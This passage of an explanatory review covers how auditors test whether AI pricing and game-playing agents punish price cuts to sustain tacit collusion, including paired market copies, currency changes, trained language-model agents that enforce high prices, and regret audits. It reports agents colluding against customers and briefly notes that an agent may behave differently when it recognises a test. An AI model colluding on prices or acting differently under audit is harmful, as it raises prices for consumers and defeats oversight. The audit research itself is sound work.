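Either response outweighs the gain of 0.4, so the tester cannot tell from the deviator's loss alone which kind of punishment it was. The tester has to record every member's loss and, where the game allows it, the target of each fine or zap. In principle, four fines of just over 0.1 would cancel the gain, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments, only fines of at least 0.3 led agents to full cooperation at every cost of punishing tested.

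Their agents also adjusted the fine to how much a player contributed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fine was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two levels of partial contribution, and 0 for contributing in full. When they tested one agent against fixed partners, it punished defectors but not cooperators.

The imitators in Eccles and colleagues' study punish collectively. If the innovator stops cleaning, they stop too, and everyone runs out of apples. Price wars among three or more firms are also collective, because a low price takes customers from every rival. Such punishment can still deter deviations, but it hurts the agents that didn't deviate at least as much as the one that did.

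In a shared-resource game, a deviation can hurt bystanders badly even if no one punishes it. *SocialJax* (2025) reports that a single defector in an open version of Harvest severely reduces the other players' rewards. The agents in that comparison followed fixed cooperative or selfish policies. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) also used fixed policies, assigning the roles to language models for whole episodes. Fixed cooperators are a useful baseline. If the deviator and the bystanders lose no more among learned partners than among fixed cooperators, the damaged resource is enough to explain the losses.

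To check that punishment follows the offender, the tester can force the same deviation on each member in turn. Whichever agent deviates should receive the extra fines or zaps. In Morri and colleagues' game, zaps reach only two squares, so an agent that stays in the orchard may be zapped more partly because it is within range more often. The tester can remove this effect by comparing zaps per opportunity to zap.

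A single deviator is also a harder test than several at once. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tested groups of six against defectors trained to exploit them. On its measure of exploitation, a lone defector scored between 1.13 and 1.60, while coalitions of two or more scored about 1.0, because more defectors leave less cooperation to exploit.

Retaliation may also come from agents that the deviator never harmed. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) disabled direct reciprocity, but agents earned about the same and still treated cooperators and defectors differently because they relied on reputation. A tester who recorded only the victim's response would have missed this punishment.

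## Testing language-model agents in copied markets

A pair of frozen Q-learners always follows the same price path from the same starting prices, so any difference after a forced cut comes from the cut. A language-model agent, however, draws each reply at random, and may answer the same prompt with 1.81 one time and 1.79 the next. If a tester ran a market of such agents twice, once with a forced cut and once without, the two price paths would diverge even if the rival ignored the cut.

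These agents also have a different kind of memory. A tester can put a Q-learner in any of its 225 states by setting two prices. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so a pricing agent's only record of its market is the text in its prompt, such as a table of past prices and profits and the notes it wrote in earlier rounds. Nobody can list all the texts that might arise, and a text the tester made up might be unlike anything the agents would write. The test therefore has to start from a market that is already running.

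### How the paired-copy test works

Tran and Yu deal with both problems by copying the running market. In outline, their test has five steps:

1. Let the agents play, then save the market together with every agent's history and notes.
2. Make two copies and give both the same random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices.
3. In one copy, replace one agent's price for a single round, either with a price 10 per cent lower or with its static best response.
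4. Let both copies run for several more rounds.
5. Compare the rival's prices and the deviator's profits in the two copies.

Each call to the model has its own seed, which depends on the session, the agent and the round. The rival should therefore give the same replies in both copies until it receives a history that includes the price cut. In the forced round, the deviator still writes its own note, and the tester changes only the deviator's price.

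If both firms charge 1.81 and the tester forces one of them down to 1.63 in one copy, a rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next round of that copy and still charges 1.81 in the other. The cut of 0.18 lowers the rival's price by 0.18, so its response is 1 per unit. The response would be 0 if the rival stayed at 1.81 and 0.5 if it went down to 1.72.

Tran and Yu also checked the pairing by comparing copies in which they forced no deviation. When they ran the model on their own servers, the rival's choices in the two copies were identical in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. Through OpenAI's commercial interface, which follows seeds only approximately, the figure was 23 to 45 per cent. The differences roughly cancelled out, with an average false response of 0.000 on the local servers and −0.024 ± 0.047 through the interface. Poor agreement between copies therefore makes the test less precise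 without clearly biasing it, so testers who use a commercial interface need more repetitions.

Tran and Yu's results all come from one-round overrides, so they can't rule out agents that punish only a repeated cut.

### What an ordinary competitor would do

The rival's response has to be compared with that of a short-sighted competitor, which also lowers its price somewhat after a cut. In the pricing game, such a firm's best price p satisfies

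(p − 1)(1 − q) = 0.25,

where q is its own sales at that price. Against a rival charging 1.81 the solution is 1.618, and against one charging 1.63 it is 1.541. The best price falls by 0.077 after a cut of 0.18, which is about 0.43 per unit. Tran and Yu call this the best-response baseline and recalculate it for each session's prices and each size of cut. It mostly lies between 0.29 and 0.44. Far above the monopoly price it drops towards zero, because there a firm's best price hardly depends on what its rival charges.

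The deviation gain is a poor substitute for this comparison. For the cut from 1.81 to 1.63, if the deviator goes straight back to 1.81 and the rival responds for one round only, the gains at δ = 0.95 are as follows, in units of one round's Nash profit:

| Rival's response per unit | Rival's next price | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the cut) | 1.81 | +0.18 |
| 0.43 (short-sighted competitor) | 1.73 | about 0 |
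| 1 (full match) | 1.63 | −0.24 |

Ordinary competition alone makes this cut break even, so a small loss would be weak evidence of punishment. The size of the response distinguishes the three rivals much more clearly.

### Changing the currency

Language models are sensitive to the numbers in their prompts, so the tester can run another check by multiplying costs, prices and customers' willingness to pay by ten. This changes only the market's unit of money, so every equilibrium, collusive or competitive, keeps the same price index. The index may change, however, if an agent follows a fixed rule about numbers.

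One of Tran and Yu's trained agents charged its cost plus 0.50. In the original market, its price was 1.50, close to the Nash price of 1.473, so the agent appeared to price competitively. When all amounts were multiplied by ten, the Nash price rose to 14.73, but the agent still added only 0.50 to its cost and charged 10.50. Its price index fell from 0.06 to −0.94, and its profit fell to about a ninth of the Nash level. Prompted models without special training had similar weaknesses. The price index of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 1.86 in the original currency to 0.98 in the larger one.

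An index that stays the same when the currency changes is weaker evidence than one that moves. An agent that always charges twice its cost has an index of 1.17 in either currency, even though its rule is as rigid as "cost plus 0.50" and it may ignore its rival entirely.

In the trading market, where colluding traders hold back their orders, the amount of random trading has the same role as the currency unit. Two Qwen3-8B traders barely adjusted their orders to it. On an index where 0 is the Nash outcome and 1 is the cartel outcome, they scored −5.10 with little random trading and 1.37 with four times as much, so an auditor who looked only at the second market would have reported a cartel.

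### Checking the test on known agents

As positive controls, Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B agents to hold the monopoly price of 1.925 and to respond to a price cut by charging the Nash price for one round. The static best response is 0.26 below the monopoly price, and the Nash price is 0.45 below it, so an agent that follows the instructions should score about 1.72 per unit of the cut. The agents scored exactly that, and the cut cost the deviator about two rounds of Nash profit. The test also detected punishment by the Q-learners from the original pricing experiments.

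The controls also showed that the test can miss punishment when traders see only the total of all orders, including random ones. Traders told to punish responded clearly when they could see each other's orders, changing their trading by 0.34 units per unit of the asset's value. When they saw only the total, they often punished noise, and their response fell to 0.06, which was not significantly different from zero. The better evidence therefore comes from the 24 tests in which uninstructed traders saw each other's orders. The response was not significant in any of them.

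For placebos, Tran and Yu changed the agents' stated goal to profit in the current round only. Qwen3-32B's response to a best-response cut was 0.51 per unit under the original goal, more than ordinary competition would explain, and 0.48 under the placebo goal. Since the agent responded almost as strongly when told to disregard the future, concern for later profits can't be the reason for the response.

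### Training against three kinds of rival

Tran and Yu then trained small models by reinforcement learning to see whether they would learn to punish. Their main method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs a group of sessions from the same starting point and makes replies that earned more than the group's average more likely. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, against three kinds of rival.

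One version of the agent trained in self-play, where every firm was a copy of it. Another trained against a tit-for-tat script. A third trained against a cheater, a script that charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all rounds. The agent could stop the cheating for ten rounds by starting a price war, which meant answering a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the cut price and the Nash price.

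After training, each agent played against a copy of itself. These are the results for the first training run of each kind, with gains measured over nine rounds in units of one round's Nash profit:

| Trained against | Usual price | Profit relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
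| The cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The self-play agent learned the markup of 0.50 and ignored its rival's prices. Its copies did not tend to undercut, so it gained nothing in training by tracking their prices. The price cut lost money even though it drew no response, because 1.50 is already close to the Nash price and charging less than that is unprofitable.

The agent trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep its price high, because each cut won customers for one round and brought a matching cut in the next. Since tit-for-tat never cuts first, the agent had no experience of being undercut, and it did nothing when its copy undercut it. Tran and Yu found in all three runs that the agents had learned to avoid price cuts that would be punished, but had not learned to punish cuts themselves.

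The agent trained against the cheater learned to copy its rival's last price, so it matched both cuts and rises in full. Q-learners in the same market, by contrast, respond to a rise by cutting their prices. When this agent and the one trained against tit-for-tat each played a copy of itself, both pairs charged 2.00 in nearly every round and earned practically the same profits, so an auditor could not tell from prices and profits which pair would punish a cut.

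Tran and Yu held both firms at 2.00 for eight rounds before the cut, to rule out the possibility that any agent would copy its rival at such prices. The agent trained against the cheater again matched the cut in full. A version trained against the same cheater but rewarded only for current profit lowered its price by 0.11 for each unit of the cut, and the agent trained against tit-for-tat did not lower its price.

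They also put one agent of each kind in the same market. When the agent trained against tit-for-tat cut its price, the cheater-trained agent matched the cut, and the agent that had cut first lost 0.49. When the cheater-trained agent cut its price, its rival did not respond, and the cheater-trained agent gained 0.40. The test can therefore show which firm enforces the price, even when both have always charged the same amount.

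This training did not reliably produce enforcement. In seven of nine runs against the cheater, the copies settled at 2.00, but a 10 per cent cut lost money in only four of those seven, and in two of the four the loss was just 0.06. In the other three, the copies matched the cut but it was still profitable. In the remaining two of the nine runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. Four out of nine is consistent with a true rate of 14 to 79 per cent. Nine similar runs with Llama-3.2-1B and larger Qwen3 models produced three pairs that enforced a high price. The runs show that such training *can* produce enforcement, but all these models have at most 4 billion parameters, so the results are little guide to how often it would do so in larger models.

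A tester also has to keep the prompt unchanged. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every round's prompt, 12 of 19 trained policies charged 1.34 in at least nine out of ten rounds instead of the price they had learned.

### Why small cuts still pay

Copying a rival's last price deters large cuts much better than small ones. Take two agents that both do this and usually charge 2.00. If the tester forces one down to 1.80, its rival charges 1.80 in the next round, while the deviator copies the rival's old price and goes back to 2.00. The low price then passes back and forth, and the deviator is the cheaper firm in every second round. The demand formula gives the deviator's gain when it is cheaper and its loss when it is dearer, again in units of one round's Nash profit:

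| Size of cut | New price | Gain when cheaper | Loss when dearer | The cut loses money if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.90 | 0.23 | 0.21 | never |
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.39 | 0.43 | δ is above 0.91 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 0.42 | 0.85 | δ is above 0.50 |

A 5 per cent cut is profitable at any discount factor because the agents' usual price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price of 1.925. Even if both firms moved permanently to 1.90, each would earn slightly more than at 2.00. In the first run's pair, with δ at 0.9, a 5 per cent cut gained 0.11 and a 20 per cent cut lost 1.22. Either agent could therefore have earned more by cutting its price slightly, so the pair was not in equilibrium even though the agents punished larger cuts.

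A 10 per cent cut is close to the threshold, which helps explain why the verdict differed between runs and also makes the length of the record important. Tran and Yu calculate that a 10 per cent cut that passes back and forth forever loses 0.18 at δ = 0.95, but gains 0.20 if the record stops after nine rounds, because those rounds include five gains and only four losses.

### Enforcement as a by-product

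This training did not reward the agent for keeping a cartel together. The cheater usually cuts its price for a round and then returns to the monopoly price, whatever the agent does short of a price war. By charging the cheater's last price, the agent often undercuts the cheater one round later and takes customers from it, so matching is a profitable way to exploit the cheater. The same habit makes undercutting unprofitable only when the agent meets a copy of itself, as might happen if competing firms bought the same product.

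The agent would have earned about 5 per cent more by answering cheats with price wars than by matching them. A war costs about a quarter of a round's Nash profit, but it prevents cheating for ten rounds. No language model learned to wage one without help. In each of the nine runs, the agent tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. GRPO strengthens replies that the model already gives, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every reply is the same. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price at random, learned to wage the war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience as the language models. With about the same experience, they learned it in one of 50 runs.

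Tran and Yu therefore replaced one in ten of the agent's responses to a cheat with a war during training, and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The agents then learned to respond this way in all four runs, and by the end they chose a war after 30 to 58 per cent of cheats without being forced to.

Most of the agents had learned to punish only in particular situations. With their copies, they settled at 2.00, a price that the cheater never charges. In three of the four runs, they only matched a 10 per cent cut from that price, so the cut was profitable. In two of those three runs, a 20 per cent cut from the monopoly price, where the cheater's cuts had started, did set off a price war. In the third, the war depended on the number of the round shown in the prompt and came only early in a session. Testing such agents from one price at one time could miss a punishment that they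 carry out at other prices or times.

### Evidence from plans and past prices

Firms are more likely to use a large model with written instructions than to train a small one. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market. In the prompt, they told each agent to maximise long-run profit, showed it the last 100 rounds and asked it to write plans and insights for its next call. Prices settled above the Nash level, and were higher when the agents were warned against undermining profitability than when they were told that lower prices sell more.

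Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about price wars kept prices up. They reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased its insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. In 3,024 trials, the agents charged on average 0.039 more than in the original runs, about a twelfth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting, implanted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Both versions erased the insights, so the erasure can't account for both effects, and the wording of the plans must have influenced the prices.

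This test forces a change to an agent's notes rather than a price cut. It shows that an agent is more reluctant to cut its price when its notes raise the prospect of a price war, but it doesn't show whether the agent's rival would actually start one. If two agents each expect retaliation that neither would carry out, their high prices are spurious collusion.

For the retaliation itself, Fish and colleagues relied on the record of ordinary play. They fitted each firm's price to both firms' prices in the previous round. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, the result was

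price = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price.

Under the other prompt, the rival's coefficient was 0.022. Fish and colleagues regard the positive coefficients as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, because firms charged less after their rival did.

A firm with no interest in punishing its rival would show the same pattern. If it chose the most profitable price given its rival's last price, its coefficient would be about 0.4 at prices between Nash and monopoly, well above GPT-4's. Tran and Yu confirmed the problem with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When told that only the current round counted, the model had a coefficient of 0.21, twice GPT-4's. With its normal goal and more reasoning, its coefficient was 0.11, almost the same as GPT-4's, but when its rival was forced to cut its price by 10 per cent, the model lowered its own price by only 0.05 ±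 0.18 for each unit of the cut.

The regression can also miss real enforcement. The cheater-trained pairs immediately match a forced price cut, but they hardly ever change their price otherwise, so the regression has almost no variation to fit. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, and the regression can't show whether the GPT-4 agents would have punished a cut.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, also without forced cuts. In runs where one firm charged a high average price, the other usually did too, which Garra takes as a sign that the firms respond to each other. But the currency unit varies from run to run, and both firms in a run share it. If two agents each followed fixed rules about numbers, their prices could rise and fall together across runs without either agent responding to the other.

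Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that measuring outcomes is the only feasible way to diagnose collusion in such opaque models. Their two criteria are that prices converge and that they stay above the Nash level. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents told to value future profits charged 22 per cent more than the Nash price, but only 7 per cent more when one of them had less access to its competitor's past prices. One would expect this drop if punishment held prices up, since a firm can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. But it would also occur if the agents used their rival's visible price as a guide in setting their own. The pair trained against tit-for-tat meets both criteria and never punishes. Copying the market is a feasible way to tell these cases apart, at least in a laboratory.

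### GPT-5.2 matches cuts but seldom reaches high prices

Of the prompted pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, punished price cuts without being told to. They ran eight sessions of 100 rounds with the prompt that had led to higher prices in the GPT-4 experiments. After a forced 10 per cent cut, the rival lowered its price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a short-sighted competitor at the same prices. When each session is treated as a single observation, the response is still above 0.77 with 95 per cent confidence.

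Yet only two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, with price indices of 0.75 and 0.88. One pair got stuck so far above the monopoly price that it earned less than the Nash profit. In another session the two firms' prices stayed far apart. Two sessions ended with low prices, and in the other two, prices were still falling when the run stopped. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, which was not significantly higher. Matching price cuts helps two firms keep whatever price they have reached, but it doesn't lead them to a high one.

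Longer runs might have ended differently. Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 for 300 rounds, and prices over the last 50 averaged 1.79, a price index of about 0.70, but they did not force a price cut in those runs.

Tran and Yu forced six more price cuts in each of the two cartel-like sessions. The rival matched them in full, lowering its price by 0.99 and 1.01 per unit of the cut, and the deviator lost 0.28 and 0.41 of a round's Nash profit. Tran and Yu then changed one sentence of the prompt in the session where both firms charged 1.81, so that only current profit counted. They kept the same history and the same written plans, which included the rule to match a cut. The response dropped to 0.40 per unit, about what ordinary competition would produce. The agent followed the rule only when its goal included future profits.

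The deviator lost 0.29 on average from the cuts in this last test, as much as against the punishing version. Part of that loss came from the deviator's own later prices, which also changed after the cut. Tran and Yu therefore judge GPT-5.2 by the size of its response. Their verdict is based on one commercial model in one market, and they chose the two sessions for the extra cuts after seeing the prices in those sessions.

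### Writing about price wars and waging them

Auditors still need to force a price cut even though language-model agents write down their reasoning, because a model can mention retaliation without carrying it out. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and it did retaliate against a cut. Other models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses, but none of those models punished a cut.

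Talk of cooperation was just as unreliable a sign of enforcement. When Qwen3-8B traders could send each other a short message each round, about four in five of the messages that Tran and Yu coded for the main comparison proposed cooperating. None contained a threat against a trader who deviated, and no trader responded to a forced deviation. The cheater-trained pricing agents kept no notes, so a search of their text would have found nothing, but some enforced high prices.

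The implanted plans show that notes can influence prices, so the notes have some value as evidence. A tester can use a written rule, such as GPT-5.2's "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", to decide which price cut to force and what response to expect.

### One defection in a prisoner's dilemma

Experiments with simpler games tested language models with forced deviations before the pricing studies did. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a script that defected once and cooperated in every later round, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection.

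This permanent defection could be grim-trigger punishment for the one lapse, or it could be exploitation of a partner that never retaliates. Defecting in every round earns the most against a partner that will cooperate whatever happens. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defecting can be the optimal choice against such a partner, especially when the players know how many rounds there are. GPT-4 also defected throughout when the prompt told it in advance that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate.

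*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found a similar lack of forgiveness in five-round games between GPT players told to be fair or selfish. Two fair players cooperated almost all the time. But after a fair player had cooperated and its partner had defected, the fair player cooperated in the next round only about 2 per cent of the time. The experiment did not force these defections. They came mostly from selfish players, who were likely to defect again, so defecting in response made sense as self-protection, whether or not it was also meant as punishment.

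A partner that reciprocates would separate these motives better. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models against 13 scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat and a suspicious version that defects in the first round and plays tit-for-tat afterwards. Only the opening move differs, so comparing a model's play against the two scripts gives the effect of a single defection. Both scripts copy the model's last move, so an agent that wants to exploit its partner gains little by defecting against either, while an agent that forgives can restore cooperation with both. However, the prompts in that study include the number of rounds, which is ten. A model may defect near the end just because its partner has no later round in which to respond, so the comparison is most informative in the early rounds.

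## Auditing agents in use

In a simulation, a tester has both agents' policies, knows the demand formula and can rerun the market. An auditor of real firms rarely has all of this. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, an authority has only some or all of the prices that the firms have charged. At the middle level, it can query the firms' frozen policies for the price each would charge in any state. At the highest, it also has the code, the training data and the full price history. Some agents fall between these levels because an auditor can run them but cannot query every state. Sometimes an auditor can also change prices in the real market.

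### When the auditor has the policies

An auditor who holds both firms' lists of prices can look up every response and compute exact best responses. Sivachandran and Paleja propose a simpler measure. It compares the prices a firm charges after its rival has cooperated with those it charges after its rival has defected:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all prices, of |probability after cooperation − probability after defection|

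Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if the firm prices identically in both cases and 1 if the two sets of prices never overlap. If a firm charges the high price 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 30 per cent after defection, and the low price otherwise, the distance is 0.6.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that when two firms sustain a non-Nash outcome by credible punishment, this distance cannot be too small:

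distance ≥ (1 − δ)Δ / (highest profit − lowest profit)

Here Δ is the discounted profit the deviator loses to punishment, counted from the round after its cut, and the denominator uses single-round profits. The proof uses a deviator that returns to the agreed price while its rival punishes it. If the scheme is credible, this earns the deviator no more than its prescribed response to punishment would, so it still loses at least Δ compared with uninterrupted cooperation. Its own prices are the same as under cooperation, so the whole loss comes from the rival's prices. In any one round, a change in the rival's price distribution can lower the deviator's expected profit by at most the distance times the range of possible profits. Summing this limit over the discounted rounds gives the bound.

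For two grim-trigger firms in the two-price game, the bound is 0.1146/0.2499, or about 0.46. For two firms playing win-stay, lose-shift, the bound is only 0.023, because the punishment lasts one round. If the firm's own last price was high, the actual distance is 1 under both rules.

The result also depends on which states the auditor averages over. Suppose an auditor weights all four states of the two-price game equally. Whether its rival last charged the high or the low price, a win-stay, lose-shift firm charges high in one of the two matching states and low in the other. The distance is then 0, even though the firm punishes every lone price cut. The proof excludes this case by assuming a single price distribution for the whole punishment, whereas a win-stay, lose-shift firm changes its price after one round. An auditor should therefore hold the firm's own last price at its usual level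 and vary only the rival's.

A large distance does not prove punishment. In the 15-price duopoly, a short-sighted competitor also lowers its price after its rival cuts from 1.78 to 1.60. It never charges the same price after the cut as it would have without it, so its distance is 1, the same as grim trigger's. A firm that *raised* its price after every cut would also score 1. Sivachandran and Paleja's software filters out responses in the wrong direction, but the short-sighted competitor would pass the filter.

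Eschenbaum and Meylahn instead measure the map of which state leads to which, without needing to know demand or even which prices are high. They start with a three-price, nine-state version of the duopoly, for which they know all 101 equilibria. In a purely competitive equilibrium, every state leads straight to the usual prices. In the collusive examples they draw, seven of the nine states lead first to a pair of low prices, and play then returns to the high price. A map in which many routes pass through one state therefore suggests punishment followed by forgiveness. Among 1,800 trained pairs in the 15-price duopoly, three measures of this kind had absolute correlations with the profit index of between 0.57 and 0.67.

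These measures miss grim trigger because they cover only the largest group of connected states. Firms playing grim trigger never return to the high price after a cut, so the high price forms a small group of its own. Of the 28 equilibria that look competitive by these measures, 27 contain collusion of this kind. The measures also miss two firms that always charge the high price, because every state leads straight to their usual prices, as in a competitive market. That result is correct for a test of punishment, but an authority concerned about high prices would miss these firms.

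### When the auditor can only run the agents

Neural networks and language models have too many possible inputs for an auditor to check them all. Harrington distinguishes static testing, which means reading a program's code, from dynamic testing, which means running it on chosen inputs. He expects static testing to be of little use for deep learning. For dynamic testing, he suggests changing only the rivals' past prices, under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. This shows how the program responds to a rival's price cut. To find out whether the cut would be profitable, the auditor has to build a replica of the market and let the agents keep setting prices in it.

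The replica has to match the original wherever a difference could change the response or its cost:

| Feature to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The rival's actual program | High prices may collapse with an unfamiliar partner |
| The version in use at the time, with its memory | The program may have learned a different rule since then |
| Demand and costs | A cut that loses money in the market may pay in the replica |
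| What each program sees, and when | A program can't respond to a cut that it doesn't see |
| The available prices and the currency unit | A program with a fixed rule about numbers may change its behaviour |
| The marketplace's own rules | Search rankings affect how many customers a cut wins |

The first row means an authority should obtain the programs of all the main competitors. With only one firm's program and a stand-in for its rival's, the auditor would be testing a pair that never set prices together. The second row is a problem for any program that keeps learning, because it may have changed since it set the suspicious prices, perhaps a year earlier. Firms would have to store dated copies so that an auditor could test the version that set those prices. The last row reflects a warning from Assad and colleagues that nobody can understand pricing algorithms without considering the rules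 of the marketplace where they operate.

An agent may also act differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Changing prices in a live market

A firm that cooperates with an auditor can cut its real price for a short time and watch how its rivals respond. This needs no replica, but the firm loses money. In the simulated pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, a one-round cut to the static best response cost the deviator slightly more than half a round's profit on average. The rival also loses money. If both firms usually charge 1.78 and one cuts to 1.60, the other's profit falls by about 30 per cent in that round, before any price war begins. Customers gain while prices are low, but a forced price rise, which is a useful control, would cost them money and so is harder to justify in a real market.

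Smaller cuts cost the firm less, but the rival's response is harder to interpret because prices also move for other reasons. Suppose a rival's price typically varies by 3 per cent from week to week and the firm cuts its own by 5 per cent. A rival that matches the cut in full lowers its price by 5 per cent, while an ordinary competitor that follows 40 per cent of the cut lowers its price by 2 per cent. If the auditor compares each market that has a forced cut with a similar market that has none, about 16 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between these two responses at the 5 per cent significance level. A cut of only 2.5 per cent would require about 63 pairs. A very small cut might also draw no punishment from a rival that punishes large ones.

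The auditor should choose at random which market in each pair gets the cut. Otherwise the firm might cut prices where it already expects demand to fall, and the fall in demand would lower its rivals' prices even without the cut. The comparison markets must also be separate from the test markets. If a rival operates in both and responds to a cut in one by lowering its prices everywhere, the difference between the markets will understate its response.

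Programs in a live market keep learning during a test, so the test can change the behavior it is meant to examine. After several forced price cuts, the auditor may be measuring a response that a rival program learned from the earlier cuts.

### When there are only records

An auditor who cannot force a deviation has to look for deviations, or something like them, in past prices. Economists have looked for evidence of cartels in price wars. If firms collude as in Green and Porter's model, long spells of high prices should alternate with short price wars.

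In a 1983 study, Porter looked for this pattern in the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. He used weekly prices and shipments to estimate demand and the railways' pricing together, allowing pricing to switch between a cooperative and a more competitive level. Shipping on the Great Lakes, which competed with the railways but stopped in winter, helped him separate changes in demand from changes in the railways' conduct. He found switches in pricing that demand did not explain, which is evidence that the cartel sometimes broke down. This does not show that a railway had cheated before each price war, since price wars in Green and Porter's model can start without any cheating.

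Common costs make it hard to infer retaliation from price records. If the wholesale price of petrol falls, two competing stations will both cut their prices, and if one does so a few hours after the other, the record will look like a cut followed by retaliation. A shared fall in demand has the same effect. Regressions of one firm's price on its rival's last price have the same problem.

Shocks that affect only one firm give better evidence. If a software fault makes one shop charge too little for a day, total demand and its rivals' costs stay the same, so the fault comes close to a forced deviation. The auditor still has to compare the rivals' response with how they would respond under ordinary competition. A lasting fall in one firm's costs is harder to interpret, because it gives the firm a reason to charge less permanently, and its rivals may adjust to that without punishing it.

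The petrol market also allows a comparison of markets with and without pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, some of which appear to have adopted such algorithms from 2017. Nobody published a list of adopters, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps, or faster in response to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within eight weeks.

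Better-run stations may be more likely to adopt new software and may also earn higher margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, a factor that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margins. Stations without a competitor in their postcode area saw no significant change in margins after adopting. Where two stations competed, margins were about 28 per cent higher if both had adopted than if neither had, but did not change if only one had. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted.

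Better demand forecasting is unlikely to explain this pattern, since it should also help a station without competitors. The researchers read the year's delay as a sign that the algorithms had learned to collude tacitly. But linked learning errors may also take a year to produce high prices, and the study does not measure how one station responds when the other cuts its price. It therefore provides much stronger evidence that the algorithms affected competition than that they punished price cuts.

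### Auditing for unclaimed profit

A regret audit uses a seller's own records to check whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) introduced an audit of this kind in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the replacement price that would have earned the most in the rounds where the seller charged it, holding rivals' prices fixed. The extra profit from making all these replacements is the seller's calibrated regret, also called swap regret.

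The auditor replaces each price separately because a seller's choice of price can reveal what it knew. If a hotel charges 100 on quiet nights and 150 on busy ones, the auditor checks, for each kind of night, whether the hotel would have earned more at a different price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends this approach because it doesn't require source code and because any seller can pass by pricing competitively, whatever its rivals do.

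In the two-price game, two firms that always charge the high price could each have earned another 0.0304 per round by charging the low price. The regret audit holds the rival's prices fixed, so this figure is the same whether the firms follow grim trigger or ignore each other completely. A forced price cut distinguishes the two pairs immediately. The audit fails both pairs, which is its purpose as a rule for competitive pricing. It tests whether each seller made the most of the prices it faced, regardless of why a seller failed to.

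The audit also has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The 2024 method required sellers to give every possible price some chance of being chosen. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxed this requirement by using the highest regret compatible with the data. A seller can then fail the audit because its records contain too little information about demand.

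Costs also complicate the audit, because a high price may be competitive for a firm with high costs. The audit considers every cost in a plausible range and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. Suppose two firms with a unit cost of 1 both charge 1.78. By the demand formula, either could earn 10 per cent more in a round by charging about 1.60. But if a firm's unit cost were 1.35, its best response to a rival charging 1.78 would be to charge 1.78 as well. If the auditor accepts costs of up to 1.40, both firms pass. The verdict depends heavily on how well the auditor can limit the range of costs.

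*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes conduct that neither regret audits nor tests of price levels detect. Each seller's prices, taken alone, have the same distribution as in an honest market, but the sellers profit from how their prices move together. Lawful shared software can produce the same pattern as a conspiracy. The paper suggests that auditors ask how many independent decision-makers a market really has.

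### Missed and false findings

A forced-deviation test can miss punishment that only a larger, longer or differently timed deviation would trigger. Some of Tran and Yu's agents, for example, deterred large cuts but not small ones. Auditors who report a negative result should therefore state the sizes, lengths and timing of the deviations they tried.

False findings come mainly from mistaking ordinary competition, or a loss that the deviator brings on itself, for punishment.

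The chance that a flagged pair is collusive also depends on how common collusion is. Harrington recommends comparing rules by their likelihood ratio, which is the chance of flagging a collusive algorithm divided by the chance of flagging a competitive one. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of collusive pairs and 5 per cent of competitive ones, a ratio of 16. If one pair in ten is collusive, 64 per cent of the flagged pairs are collusive. If one in a hundred is, only 14 per cent are. An authority that screened every online market would mostly accuse firms that were competing, whereas one that tested only markets with unexplained high prices would be right much more often.

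Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tries 20 unrelated deviations on a competitive pair, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Auditors can limit this error by choosing the deviations and the threshold in advance and confirming any finding in a fresh run.

### High prices without threats

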